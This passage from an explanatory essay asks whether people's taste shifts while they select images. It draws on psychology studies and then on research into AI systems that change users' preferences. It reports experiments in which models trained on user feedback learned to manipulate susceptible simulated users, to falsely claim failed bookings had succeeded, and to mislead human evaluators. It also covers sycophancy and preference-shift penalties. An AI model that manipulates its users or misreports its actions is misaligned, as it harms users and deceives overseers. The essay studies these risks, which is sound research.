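Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if people had graded for an hour or two, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep raising questions that the existing rules don't answer. But their participants had little time to repeat the process, so the study can't show how long the drift lasts. It also had no comparison group, and nobody graded the same outputs again after a break. The study is good evidence that people can't write complete criteria before they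 see any outputs, but much weaker evidence that their underlying taste changed.

### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists have tested more directly whether choosing something makes people like it more, mostly with a design that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. A person ranks a set of objects, chooses between two with close rankings, and then ranks the set again. The chosen object usually rises in the second ranking and the rejected one falls. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Someone who has turned down an attractive picture can reduce the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

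Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and her choice is another. If she ranks print A seventh and print B ninth but then chooses B, the first ranking probably overstated how much she preferred A. When she ranks them again, B is likely to rise, whether or not choosing it affected her.

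They illustrate the problem with three fruits. Suppose all six possible rankings of an apple, a banana and a cherry are equally common. Among people who choose the apple over the banana, only three rankings remain:

1. apple, banana, cherry
2. apple, cherry, banana
3. cherry, apple, banana

The cherry is above the banana in two of the three rankings. So if researchers now offer these people a banana or a cherry, about two thirds will take the cherry. Researchers who expected an even split would wrongly conclude that rejecting the banana had made people like it less.

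Chen and Risen then ran an experiment with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints by painters such as Monet and Kandinsky. Half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before ranking the set again, as in Brehm's design. The other half chose only after the second ranking. The table shows the number of places the chosen print rose between the two rankings plus the number the rejected print fell.

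| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Students who chose their seventh print | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Students who chose their ninth print | 4.17 | 3.36 |

In the second group, the prints moved apart before the students chose between them, so the choice can't have been the cause. They moved about four fifths as far as in the first group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But with 40 students in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a moderate effect. It showed that most of the apparent effect of choosing could be an illusion, but not whether some of it was real.

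The experiment also provides evidence about how stable people's taste in art is over a few minutes. Among the students who chose last, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order, but 23% of them reversed their seventh and ninth prints. These results fit the idea that people have a fairly stable overall ranking and decide close calls on the spot, although some students may have remembered where they put their favourites.

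Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem behind Chen and Risen's argument was incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. Psychologists still had to correct their designs, because the experimental result doesn't depend on the theorem. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies that used the old design and did not address the criticism.

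*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. It found that choosing changed preferences by 0.40 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and found no sign that publication bias explained the effect. In Chen and Risen's experiment, that would be about 1.2 places out of 15, shared between the chosen print's rise and the rejected print's fall. The meta-analysis is the best evidence that selecting can change taste, but the change from a single choice is modest.

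People's ratings changed after a blind choice in one experiment but not in another. In experiments of this kind, Alós-Ferrer and Granic explain, researchers tell participants that they are choosing subliminally, while a computer picks at random. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, and their ratings changed even though their existing preferences could not have guided the choice. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people made a blind choice between two landscape pictures that they liked equally, and their ratings of the pictures didn't change.

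Alós-Ferrer and Granic looked for the effect in choices between money lotteries, without deceiving anyone. Each participant first made eight choices between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. Chance determined which, so choosing or rejecting the targets did not reflect the participant's taste. Participants then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. The main analysis covered the 586 people who had taken the obviously better lottery every time. Those who had chosen the targets in the first round chose them in 6.05 of the eight later pairs on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them.

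This result is evidence against the idea that people automatically come to like whatever they pick. It is less informative about hard choices, because rejecting an obviously worse lottery gives people no reason to feel uncomfortable. A selector comparing 15 similar images makes many hard choices, so her choices are more like those in the studies that Enisman and colleagues combined.

Evidence about how long the effect lasts is mixed. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one early study in which ratings of books stayed the same for 30 minutes after the choice, and another in which a change in ratings of jobs had disappeared after 90 minutes. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people still rated their chosen holiday destinations more highly three years later, but only if they had chosen for themselves rather than on a computer's instruction.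 This contrast alone doesn't answer Chen and Risen's objection, because only a person's own choice reveals what she likes.

If choosing an image makes a person like it more, several rounds of choosing alien faces should have made Stanley fonder of them and less likely to abandon them. So this effect doesn't easily explain why he switched to cars, though it could help explain why he kept choosing car-like shapes after picking the first one. In general, it would tend to make selectors more attached to the kind of image they are already choosing.

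### Growing tired of a picture, or fond of it

A selector also sees many similar images, and seeing something repeatedly can change how much people like it, even if they never choose it. Psychologists call an increase in liking from repetition alone the mere exposure effect. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, describe a 2003 experiment in which the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed students famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. These students later preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen them in class. Cutting concluded that exposure helps explain which paintings enter the artistic canon.

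Meskin and colleagues suspected that the quality of the paintings matters too. They showed people works by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work many critics consider kitsch. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. This didn't happen with Millais's paintings, which people came to like more, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*

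If repeated exposure simply made people like things more, they should have come to like both painters' work more. Meskin and colleagues propose a rough test in which bad art is whatever people like less as they see more of it, but two painters can't establish that rule, because Kinkade and Millais differ in much more than quality.

They also report that they considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as bad art in a follow-up experiment, but dropped him when his work started to grow on them. Researchers who drop the examples they come to like are likely to find that bad art doesn't grow on people. The anecdote is still informative about taste, because they expected to dislike the paintings and ended up liking them without anyone trying to persuade them.

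Whether repetition raises or lowers liking also depends on what people are doing while they look. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) distinguishes mere exposure experiments from studies of aesthetic fatigue. In mere exposure experiments, people first see the pictures without having to judge them, and tend to like them more when they rate them afterwards. In fatigue studies, people judge pictures continuously, and their ratings fall as the pictures repeat. A person breeding images judges every screen, which is closer to the fatigue studies, so the shrinking novelty bonus in the face and car example is a reasonable assumption.

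How liking changes also depends on the kind of picture. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* discusses a theory in which people enjoy a picture while they are still learning it and then get bored, which may happen sooner with simple pictures than with complex ones. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, people with little experience of art came to like demanding portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after merely becoming familiar with them. People who knew more about art came to like the same portraits more from familiarity alone. So continuous judging doesn't always tire people, and it can make them like a demanding picture more.

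Boredom that goes away after a rest is compatible with a fixed taste. If people still like the demanding portraits more a month later, their ranking of pictures has changed. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure liking again after a long enough gap, not just at the end of the session.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Taste can stay fixed or change only if the selector has one to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the judgements in RLHF data don't reflect a preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from the political scientist Philip Converse. He found in 1964 that many people had no opinion on a political question but answered anyway, so their answers were essentially random when they were asked the same question months apart.

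Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale. PRISM contains ratings of chatbots' responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful users' requests are. They compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

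In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they took to be the cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | Someone rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | Someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54 |
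| Faulty measurement | 4 | Someone rated a response that only repeated the prompt at 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Someone rated agreement with a political statement at 63 and 85 |

The 25 cases are 57% of the table, not of all ratings, because the table includes only cases that met the test for inconsistency. The sorting also relied on whether the content seemed to give anyone a reason to care, which is a sensible guide but doesn't show what the person was thinking. Takagi observed that people rate candidates relative to the others on screen. This suggests another explanation for the greeting, which could look excellent beside a rude reply and dull beside a charming one.

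Inconsistency also affected majority verdicts. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. Averaging should remove most random error, but not this tendency of less consistent annotators to judge more leniently.

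But removing these annotators may not make the labels more accurate. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the limits of the scale. Filtering could then remove people with moderate views as well as people with no views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models. They do have some evidence against carelessness as the explanation, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

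The choices people made on Picbreeder can't all have been arbitrary, since breeding from randomly chosen parents produced nothing recognisable. But a single click on one of 15 similar blobs early in a session may be nearly arbitrary, much like a rating of "Hello".

The order of a person's answers can help distinguish random choices from choices that changed over time. Suppose she sees the same pair, a face and a car, six times and chooses each three times. If she is choosing at random, all 20 possible orders are equally likely, and only one has all the faces first. That order suggests that something about her changed partway through, but it could be boredom rather than a change in taste.

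### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by following the same people throughout, which would rule out a change of selector as the cause. Participants would first look through a gallery of what the program can produce, including faces and cars, so that they already knew cars were possible. Before any breeding began, they would choose between pairs of faces and cars on two different days, to measure how often they contradict themselves.

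The researchers would then assign each person at random to one of three groups. The first would breed images with a program that introduces car-like shapes partway through. The second would use a program that never introduces them. The third would watch recordings of the first group's sessions without choosing anything.

A week later, everyone would choose between faces and cars they had never seen before. All the pictures would be equally new, so the novelty bonus could no longer favour the car. The researchers could also pair some new pictures with familiar ones to test whether people had come to value novelty more.

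| If this is true | Choices a week later |
|---|---|
| Taste is fixed and only novelty changed | All three groups choose much as they did at the start |
| Seeing the images changes taste | Both the people who bred cars and the people who watched choose differently from the second group |
| Choosing the images changes taste | The people who bred images with car-like shapes change more than those who watched |
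| People have no real preference | Answers to repeated pairs conflict in no particular order, in every group |

Chen and Risen's objection applies here too. People who pick the first car-like shape may have liked cars all along, so comparing them with people who ignored it would make their taste appear to have changed. The researchers would have to compare whole groups, including everyone who was offered a car-like shape and didn't want it.

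Asking participants every few rounds what they were trying to make would also help. But the questions might influence the answers, a problem that Pommeranz and colleagues emphasise. Someone exploring without a goal might invent one to have something to say, and then pursue it. Asking only half of each group would show how much effect the questions had.

The experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the average that Enisman and colleagues found. The difference between choosing and watching might well be smaller, and detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many people.

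Even if people still preferred cars a week later, someone who agreed with Stigler and Becker could say that these people had the same taste as before and had become better at appreciating cars. The distinction would make little difference for a reward model, because the scores it had learned before the session would be out of date either way.

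## How far the system's outputs shape the selector's taste

Suppose the experiment found that people who had bred or watched car-like shapes still preferred cars a week later, while people who had never seen any did not. The program would have changed the first group's taste without benefiting from it. Other kinds of system can benefit from changing people's taste, and training may lead them to do it more.

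### How a system comes to gain from changing taste

A plain breeding program can influence a user's taste through the images it is able to draw, even though it has no score that rises when she is pleased. Picbreeder's networks produce symmetrical shapes easily, so its users saw many of them, and some may have grown fonder of symmetry or tired of it.

People's selections could also favour images that change taste. An image that makes the user like similar images more will tend to leave more descendants than one that soon bores her. This process has little time to work in twenty generations, but it has more time on a site where thousands of images compete for people's attention.

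The incentive is much stronger when a learned predictor chooses the candidates. Suppose a user wants a face, and the system is bad at drawing faces but good at insects. She keeps 40% of the faces it offers and 20% of the insects. But after she has seen five insects, she comes to like them and keeps 80% of later ones.

| Images shown | Expected number kept, faces only | Expected number kept, insects only |
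|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

A predictor that considers one image at a time will offer her faces. A system trained to maximise the number of images she keeps in a session of 20 will do better by offering insects from the start, even though she wanted a face. The example assumes that seeing insects makes her like them. If they tired her instead, the system would do better by varying its images.

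AI can already predict individual taste quite accurately. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews people about images and then predicts which ones they will like. It predicted a person's taste at a given time better than other people did, and better than the same person did later. Knowing what someone likes now isn't enough to plan a change in their taste, but a system trained by trial and error can change it without a plan, by repeating whatever got more reward.

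Picbreeder's ranked front page affected which images people branched from, but a fixed rule that puts the top-rated images first is not rewarded for changing users' tastes. An incentive to change tastes appears when a site's owner tries several ranking rules and keeps the one that brings the most clicks. If the trial runs long enough, a rule that makes users easier to please can win, even if nobody intended that and no part of the software learns.

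The incentive can also arise when a developer trains the generator itself on ratings. People rate a response after reading it, so the response can affect how they rate it. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for chatbots to an objective under which everything is evaluated by the person's final cognitive state. In Bob's case, that objective favours conspiracy theories even if the system takes only one step, because Bob already believes them when he gives his rating.

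The system gains reward by influencing the judgement of whoever rates its responses. If paid workers do the rating, any effect on later users is a side effect, but if the reward comes from users' own thumbs-ups, the system gains by influencing the users themselves.

For this to happen in practice, outputs have to change what people want, the change has to raise the system's reward, and training has to find outputs that cause the change. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately.

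| Link | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|
| AI outputs change people's later judgements, opinions or choices | In experiments with people, mostly within a single session |
| AI outputs change how people rank images or designs | Only indirect evidence |
| Training leads a system to change people's preferences because this raises its reward | With simulated users only |
| Changed preferences go into the next round of training, which changes people further | One round with people; repeated rounds only in equations and simulations, plus ambiguous data from chatbot users |

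### Suggestions in a car-design program

Walton, Evans and colleagues ran the study closest to interactive evolution, *From Metrics to Meaning*. They put a program online that evolves simple two-dimensional cars and asked users to design one that would travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. Each generation had 12 cars. Users could let the program run, adjust a car by hand, or open four galleries of earlier designs and mark some for breeding. A quality diversity algorithm filled three galleries with the best cars of different types, and the fourth showed a random selection for comparison.

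The researchers collected data from 808 sessions in a month, and in half of them people just watched. Among the more active users, those who viewed at least one gallery improved on the best starting car by 373% on average, compared with 197% for those who viewed none. Viewing was associated with better cars even though it didn't require selecting or copying a design.

But people chose whether to open a gallery, and those who did stayed much longer, for an average of 22.5 minutes against 9.4, so the program had more time to improve their cars. The average improvement divided by the average time is about 17% per minute for people who viewed a gallery and 21% for those who didn't. This comparison is crude because improvements get harder as a car gets better, but it gives little reason to credit the galleries themselves.

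Walton and colleagues then ran a laboratory study in which 12 engineering students all started with the same cars and stopped after 40 generations. With the length fixed, they found no significant correlation between how much people used the galleries and how good their cars were, though twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (2024), an earlier and more cautious account of the same two studies, found no convincing evidence that the algorithm's suggestions influenced the design process more positively than random ones.

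Neither study measured taste. Everyone had the same goal, and the program displayed each car's score, so people could choose the highest-scoring car without liking it. Seven of the 12 students reported concentrating on the scores.

In the laboratory study, five students thought that the random gallery worked better overall, but three of them had selected more designs from the other gallery. The other two had selected nothing from either. A system rewarded for selections would have learned to give those three students more of what they said was less useful.

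### Judgements after seeing an AI system's outputs

Experiments that randomly assign people to see different outputs give much better evidence of influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one round of a loop in which people's judgements train a system that then affects other people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people judged 53% of all the sets to be sad. An image classifier trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

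A second group of 50 then did the task with the classifier. On their own, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the classifier, this rose to 56.3% on average and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They answered each set before they saw the classifier's answer, so they couldn't have been copying and must have learned its bias from earlier sets. A comparison group who saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

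The classifier exaggerated people's slight bias because their answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers but switched 3% of them to "sad", it developed a 3% bias. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it called every set sad. If nothing else in the data predicts the answer, the best strategy is to always give the more common one. People's choices between similar images can also be nearly arbitrary, so a model trained on them could turn a slight preference into a rule and then show people the results.

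One face can in fact be sadder than another, so someone who thinks a program is better at judging this has good reason to learn from it. In a related experiment with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. It is less clear why anyone would defer to a program about which picture they like. These results are much stronger evidence that a system can influence people's judgement than that it can influence their taste.

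In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot used images from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that drew a White man 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, and chose again. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The generated images affected later choices between real faces, but the question was about who holds a job, so people may have updated a belief without coming to like anything more. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the effect lasted.

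Writing with an AI assistant resembles interactive selection more closely, since the writer keeps accepting or rejecting its suggestions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested continuations as they typed. Hidden instructions from the researchers made it favour one side.

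People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it was good, and the opposite assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help, so they weren't simply letting it write for them. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction.

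Only 10% of people thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, and 30% did when it disagreed. Asking people whether a system has influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistant strongly one-sided to see what was possible, and they measured opinions soon after the task. They can't say whether people changed their minds because of what they read or because of what they had just written.

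GPT-3 and the early versions of Stable Diffusion are long out of date, but a more recent experiment found that generated images affect how people judge real faces. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) first collected ratings of faces from image generators released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts never mentioned attractiveness. For each of the 23 generators with enough images, people rated the faces as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale. Newer versions didn't clearly narrow this gap, which barely changed between two OpenAI models and grew across three versions of Midjourney.

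In a simulated hiring task, 570 people rated the same candidates, shown with photographs of real people. Some participants also saw candidates with generated faces that earlier raters had found highly attractive. Those participants rated the real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and put fewer of them forward for interview. Retouched photographs did not have this effect.

This is perhaps the best evidence that generated images can change the standard by which people judge other images. Developers commonly tune image generators towards what users find appealing, which makes part of the loop plausible too. But the researchers selected especially attractive faces, so ordinary generated images might have a weaker effect. People may also have rated the real candidates lower as a group while still preferring the same ones among them. An equal drop for every real face would leave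 a reward model's ranking of them unchanged, but it would matter when the model compared real faces with generated ones.

### Coming to prefer the system, or to tire of it

For a company, the most valuable change in taste would be one that makes people want to use its product more. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that sharing emotions with an AI in one short conversation made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, whether or not they had chosen the AI the first time. But they made the later choice immediately, so the effect could have faded within hours. The researchers designed a further study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day for a month, to see whether longer use changes preferences.

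Several experiments have looked at sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic responses made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it. The responses also increased people's trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. A developer who trained a model on those people's preferences would reward the flattery.

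*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for longer, through 12 sessions over three weeks, and reports the effect described in its title. The study can't show exactly how much each person's preference for AI over people shifted, because the question at the start was about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly questions were about the particular chatbot the participant was using. Comparing people who had different chatbots avoids this problem. Three weeks of repeated use is much closer to ordinary life than a single session, but the study doesn't show what happens when people stop.

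These studies are about whom people want to talk to and how they feel about it. As with Stanley's switch to cars, someone who comes to prefer an agreeable chatbot may just have learned where to get something she always liked.

Seeing more of a system's outputs can also put people off. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) reports repeated interviews with Chinese painters, who were at first curious and excited about generated images. By 2025, many were bored with them. One found them "a bit too perfect" and numbing after a while, and another felt indifferent to feeds full of AI art. The painters had professional reasons to dislike the technology, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from the interviews how much of the change came from seeing the images. Wei and colleagues' proof of "winner lock-in" doesn't cover people who, like many of these painters, lose interest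 in what a system produces.

### Training that finds the profitable change

The experiments with people compare outputs that researchers chose in advance, so they can't show whether a system would learn to produce those outputs because of their effect on people's taste. To study that, researchers have trained systems on simulated people, whose preferences they can read directly.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences were represented as a direction, with items scoring higher the closer they were to it. At each step, a user picked one item from a selection, and her preferences then shifted towards ones that the items she expected to see next would better satisfy. Users whose preferences lay in some directions also chose more consistently, which made them easier to satisfy.

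The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. The second drove users far from where they started and into one small region. The first had a similar but weaker effect, so planning only one step ahead reduced the influence without removing it.

They then trained a third recommender that gave equal weight to how well items suited the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows how well each recommender's items suited each set of preferences, totaled over an interaction.

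| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole interaction, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, though the third recommender was bound to do well on measures it had trained on. Its effect on engagement is more informative. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised version, and also lower than with the simple recommender that planned one step ahead. A company that judged the three by engagement alone would choose the unpenalised version, which changed people's tastes most.

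A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried estimating them from recorded choices. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but they overrated the unpenalised one. They gave it +1.28 instead of −0.08 on users' initial preferences, and +2.05 instead of −1.09 on the last measure. A developer relying on these estimates would have thought the unpenalised recommender was mildly good for users, when they would originally have disliked it.

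Carroll and colleagues say they set up the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting preferences. The simulation therefore shows that ordinary training will find such an opportunity when one exists, but not how often real users provide one. They took their rules for how preferences change from an economic theory rather than from measurements of actual users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did something similar with a language model. They trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users asking for personal advice, political opinions or help with bookings. Some of these users rewarded responses that were bad for them. The model started out well behaved, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging harmful choices and claiming failed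 bookings had succeeded.

In the personal advice setting, most of this behaviour persisted when only 2% of the users were susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from details about their background and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

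The training method resembles interactive evolution in that it found better-rewarded behaviour only by sampling responses at random and reinforcing those that did well. Random variation is therefore not a safeguard in itself. Picbreeder's program lacked an incentive because it didn't carry general lessons about pleasing people from one user to the next, whereas the language model improved with every batch of ratings.

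Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users designed to have exploitable weaknesses. The model mostly learned to find users who already rewarded bad behaviour, rather than to change what users wanted. It came closest to changing them when it gave advice about risky choices. Users who followed the advice had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. There is some evidence of a related problem with real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can lead a model to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. Those evaluators made mistakes, but there is no sign that their preferences changed.

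This experiment used eight-billion-parameter models from 2024, which are weak by current standards, so its details may not carry over to stronger models. The later work on sycophancy makes the experiment's main assumption more plausible, because people do come to trust and prefer chatbots that flatter them. Nobody seems to have shown that a deployed system shifted its users' taste because training had rewarded it for doing so.

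### When changed preferences train the next model

If a system changes what people say they want, and their answers then train its successor, a small effect could grow. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could leave whole populations stuck with false beliefs. The paper uses "lock-in" for a set of beliefs that becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, a broader meaning than one person being held to her old preferences.

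In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes her own noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which learns from everybody. Everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence, but the AI's estimate already includes each person's own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice.

Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. Evidence that goes from the people to the AI and back returns multiplied by:

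(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the trust in each direction between them and the system. With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. With a trust of 0.05, it is 0.25. If the product is less than 1, recycled evidence fades and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, recycled evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives. The group then becomes increasingly confident in the estimate its early errors produced, and Qiu and colleagues prove that this estimate will almost certainly be wrong.

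The threshold is lower than one might expect, but having many users doesn't guarantee that a system will cross it, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people discount each opinion more when it comes from a larger group. The model also assumes that everyone overlooks the double counting forever. Taste has no true value, so the proof can't show that a population's taste becomes wrong. The double counting would still apply, since a company might take its users' liking for a style as evidence of what people want when its own earlier images had produced much of that liking.

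In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a language model play people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. These simulated people repeatedly consulted another copy, which could see all their opinions and summarised them. On all four topics, their opinions ended up close to one extreme. Because the simulated people were language models told how much to trust the copy they consulted, the result is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for how human beings behave.

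The researchers also looked for the loop in about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, a site where people used versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' own messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They hypothesized that variety would start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, whenever the site switched to a version trained on newer human data, and this happened at all three switches they could test.

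Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the same heavy users over time, all six measures pointed to less variety after a switch, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the drop in their main measure was not. They describe the evidence as early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

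People's requests to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to what they value. Users may have learned which requests a new version handled well and stopped making the others, much as someone breeding images might give up on faces because the program draws them badly. Companies that run chatbots could test these explanations by giving the new version to a random half of their users and comparing how the two groups' requests change, including requests they make elsewhere.

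## Which preferences should count once they have changed

If a company ran that experiment and found that its system had changed what people wanted, it would still have to decide whether to serve their old preferences or their new ones. The cases of Bob and Diana, whose scores are identical, suggest that it couldn't make this decision from scores alone.

### One user, two stories

A user of an image generator starts out wanting faces. By her original taste, a face scores 5 and a car scores 0. Seeing a single car permanently changes her taste, so that a face scores 1 and a car scores 8. The system shows her four images, one per step. Showing faces counts as inaction and leaves her taste unchanged.

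Two stories fit these numbers. In the first, the system tries something unusual, and she discovers that she loves pictures of cars. In the second, a car maker has paid to have the picture shown to her, along with a made-up claim that serious artists no longer depict faces. She believes the claim and loses interest in faces.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the real-time and initial objectives from Bob's case. The other six are:

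- Final reward scores every step by the taste she ends up with.
- Natural-shift reward scores each step by the taste she would have had by then if the system had done nothing.
- Constrained real-time reward uses her taste at each moment, but allows only policies that let her taste develop as it would have under inaction.
- Myopic reward considers only the next image.
- Privileged reward scores everything by one taste that the developer has picked as the right one.
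- Unambiguous desirability allows a policy only if every taste she could have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other can improve on for one taste without doing worse by another.

| Objective | Four faces | Four cars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 20 | 24 | Cars |
| Final | 20 | 32 | Cars |
| Initial | 20 | 0 | Faces |
| Natural-shift | 20 | 0 | Faces |
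| Constrained real-time | 20 | Not allowed | Faces |
| Myopic (next image only) | 5 | 0 | Faces |
| Privileged, original taste | 20 | 0 | Faces |
| Privileged, later taste | 4 | 32 | Cars |
| Unambiguous desirability | 20 by original taste, 4 by later taste | 0 by original taste, 32 by later taste | Faces |

Under the real-time objective, the first car scores 0 and the next three score 8 each. Under final reward, even the first car scores 8, although she didn't want it when it appeared. Mixing faces and cars doesn't score higher under any of the objectives. The constrained objective would allow a car at the last step, when it's too late for the change to affect any score, but that car would score 0.

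Every objective treats the two stories the same way, because the numbers are the same in both. Real-time and final reward allow both the happy discovery and the paid placement. Five of the others forbid both. Privileged reward can allow both or forbid both, but a developer who privileges the later taste in order to allow the discovery also allows the placement.

The two answers in favour of cars also depend on comparing scores from before and after the change. If we halve all her later scores, she still prefers cars to faces by the same ratio, but four cars now total 12 under the real-time objective and 16 under final reward, both less than the alternative's 20. We can't tell from her choices whether an 8 after the change is worth more than a 5 before it, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. Unambiguous desirability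 avoids the problem because it only compares totals scored by the same taste.

The objectives that favour faces here don't always lead to cautious choices. In the reluctant poet example, the natural-shift and myopic objectives also push him into a life he hates.

### The cost of always showing faces

A system that never shows the user a car protects her from the paid placement but also keeps her from making the discovery. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must not cause value change illegitimately or prevent legitimate change.

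The natural-shift objective allows for some change in preferences. Suppose the user buys a car and would come to love pictures of cars after two steps whatever the system did. The best policy would then be to show two faces followed by two cars, for a total of 26, while the best policy under the initial objective would still be to show four faces. But the natural-shift objective doesn't reward the system for helping her develop in ways she wouldn't have managed alone, which is the purpose of a teacher or a therapist.

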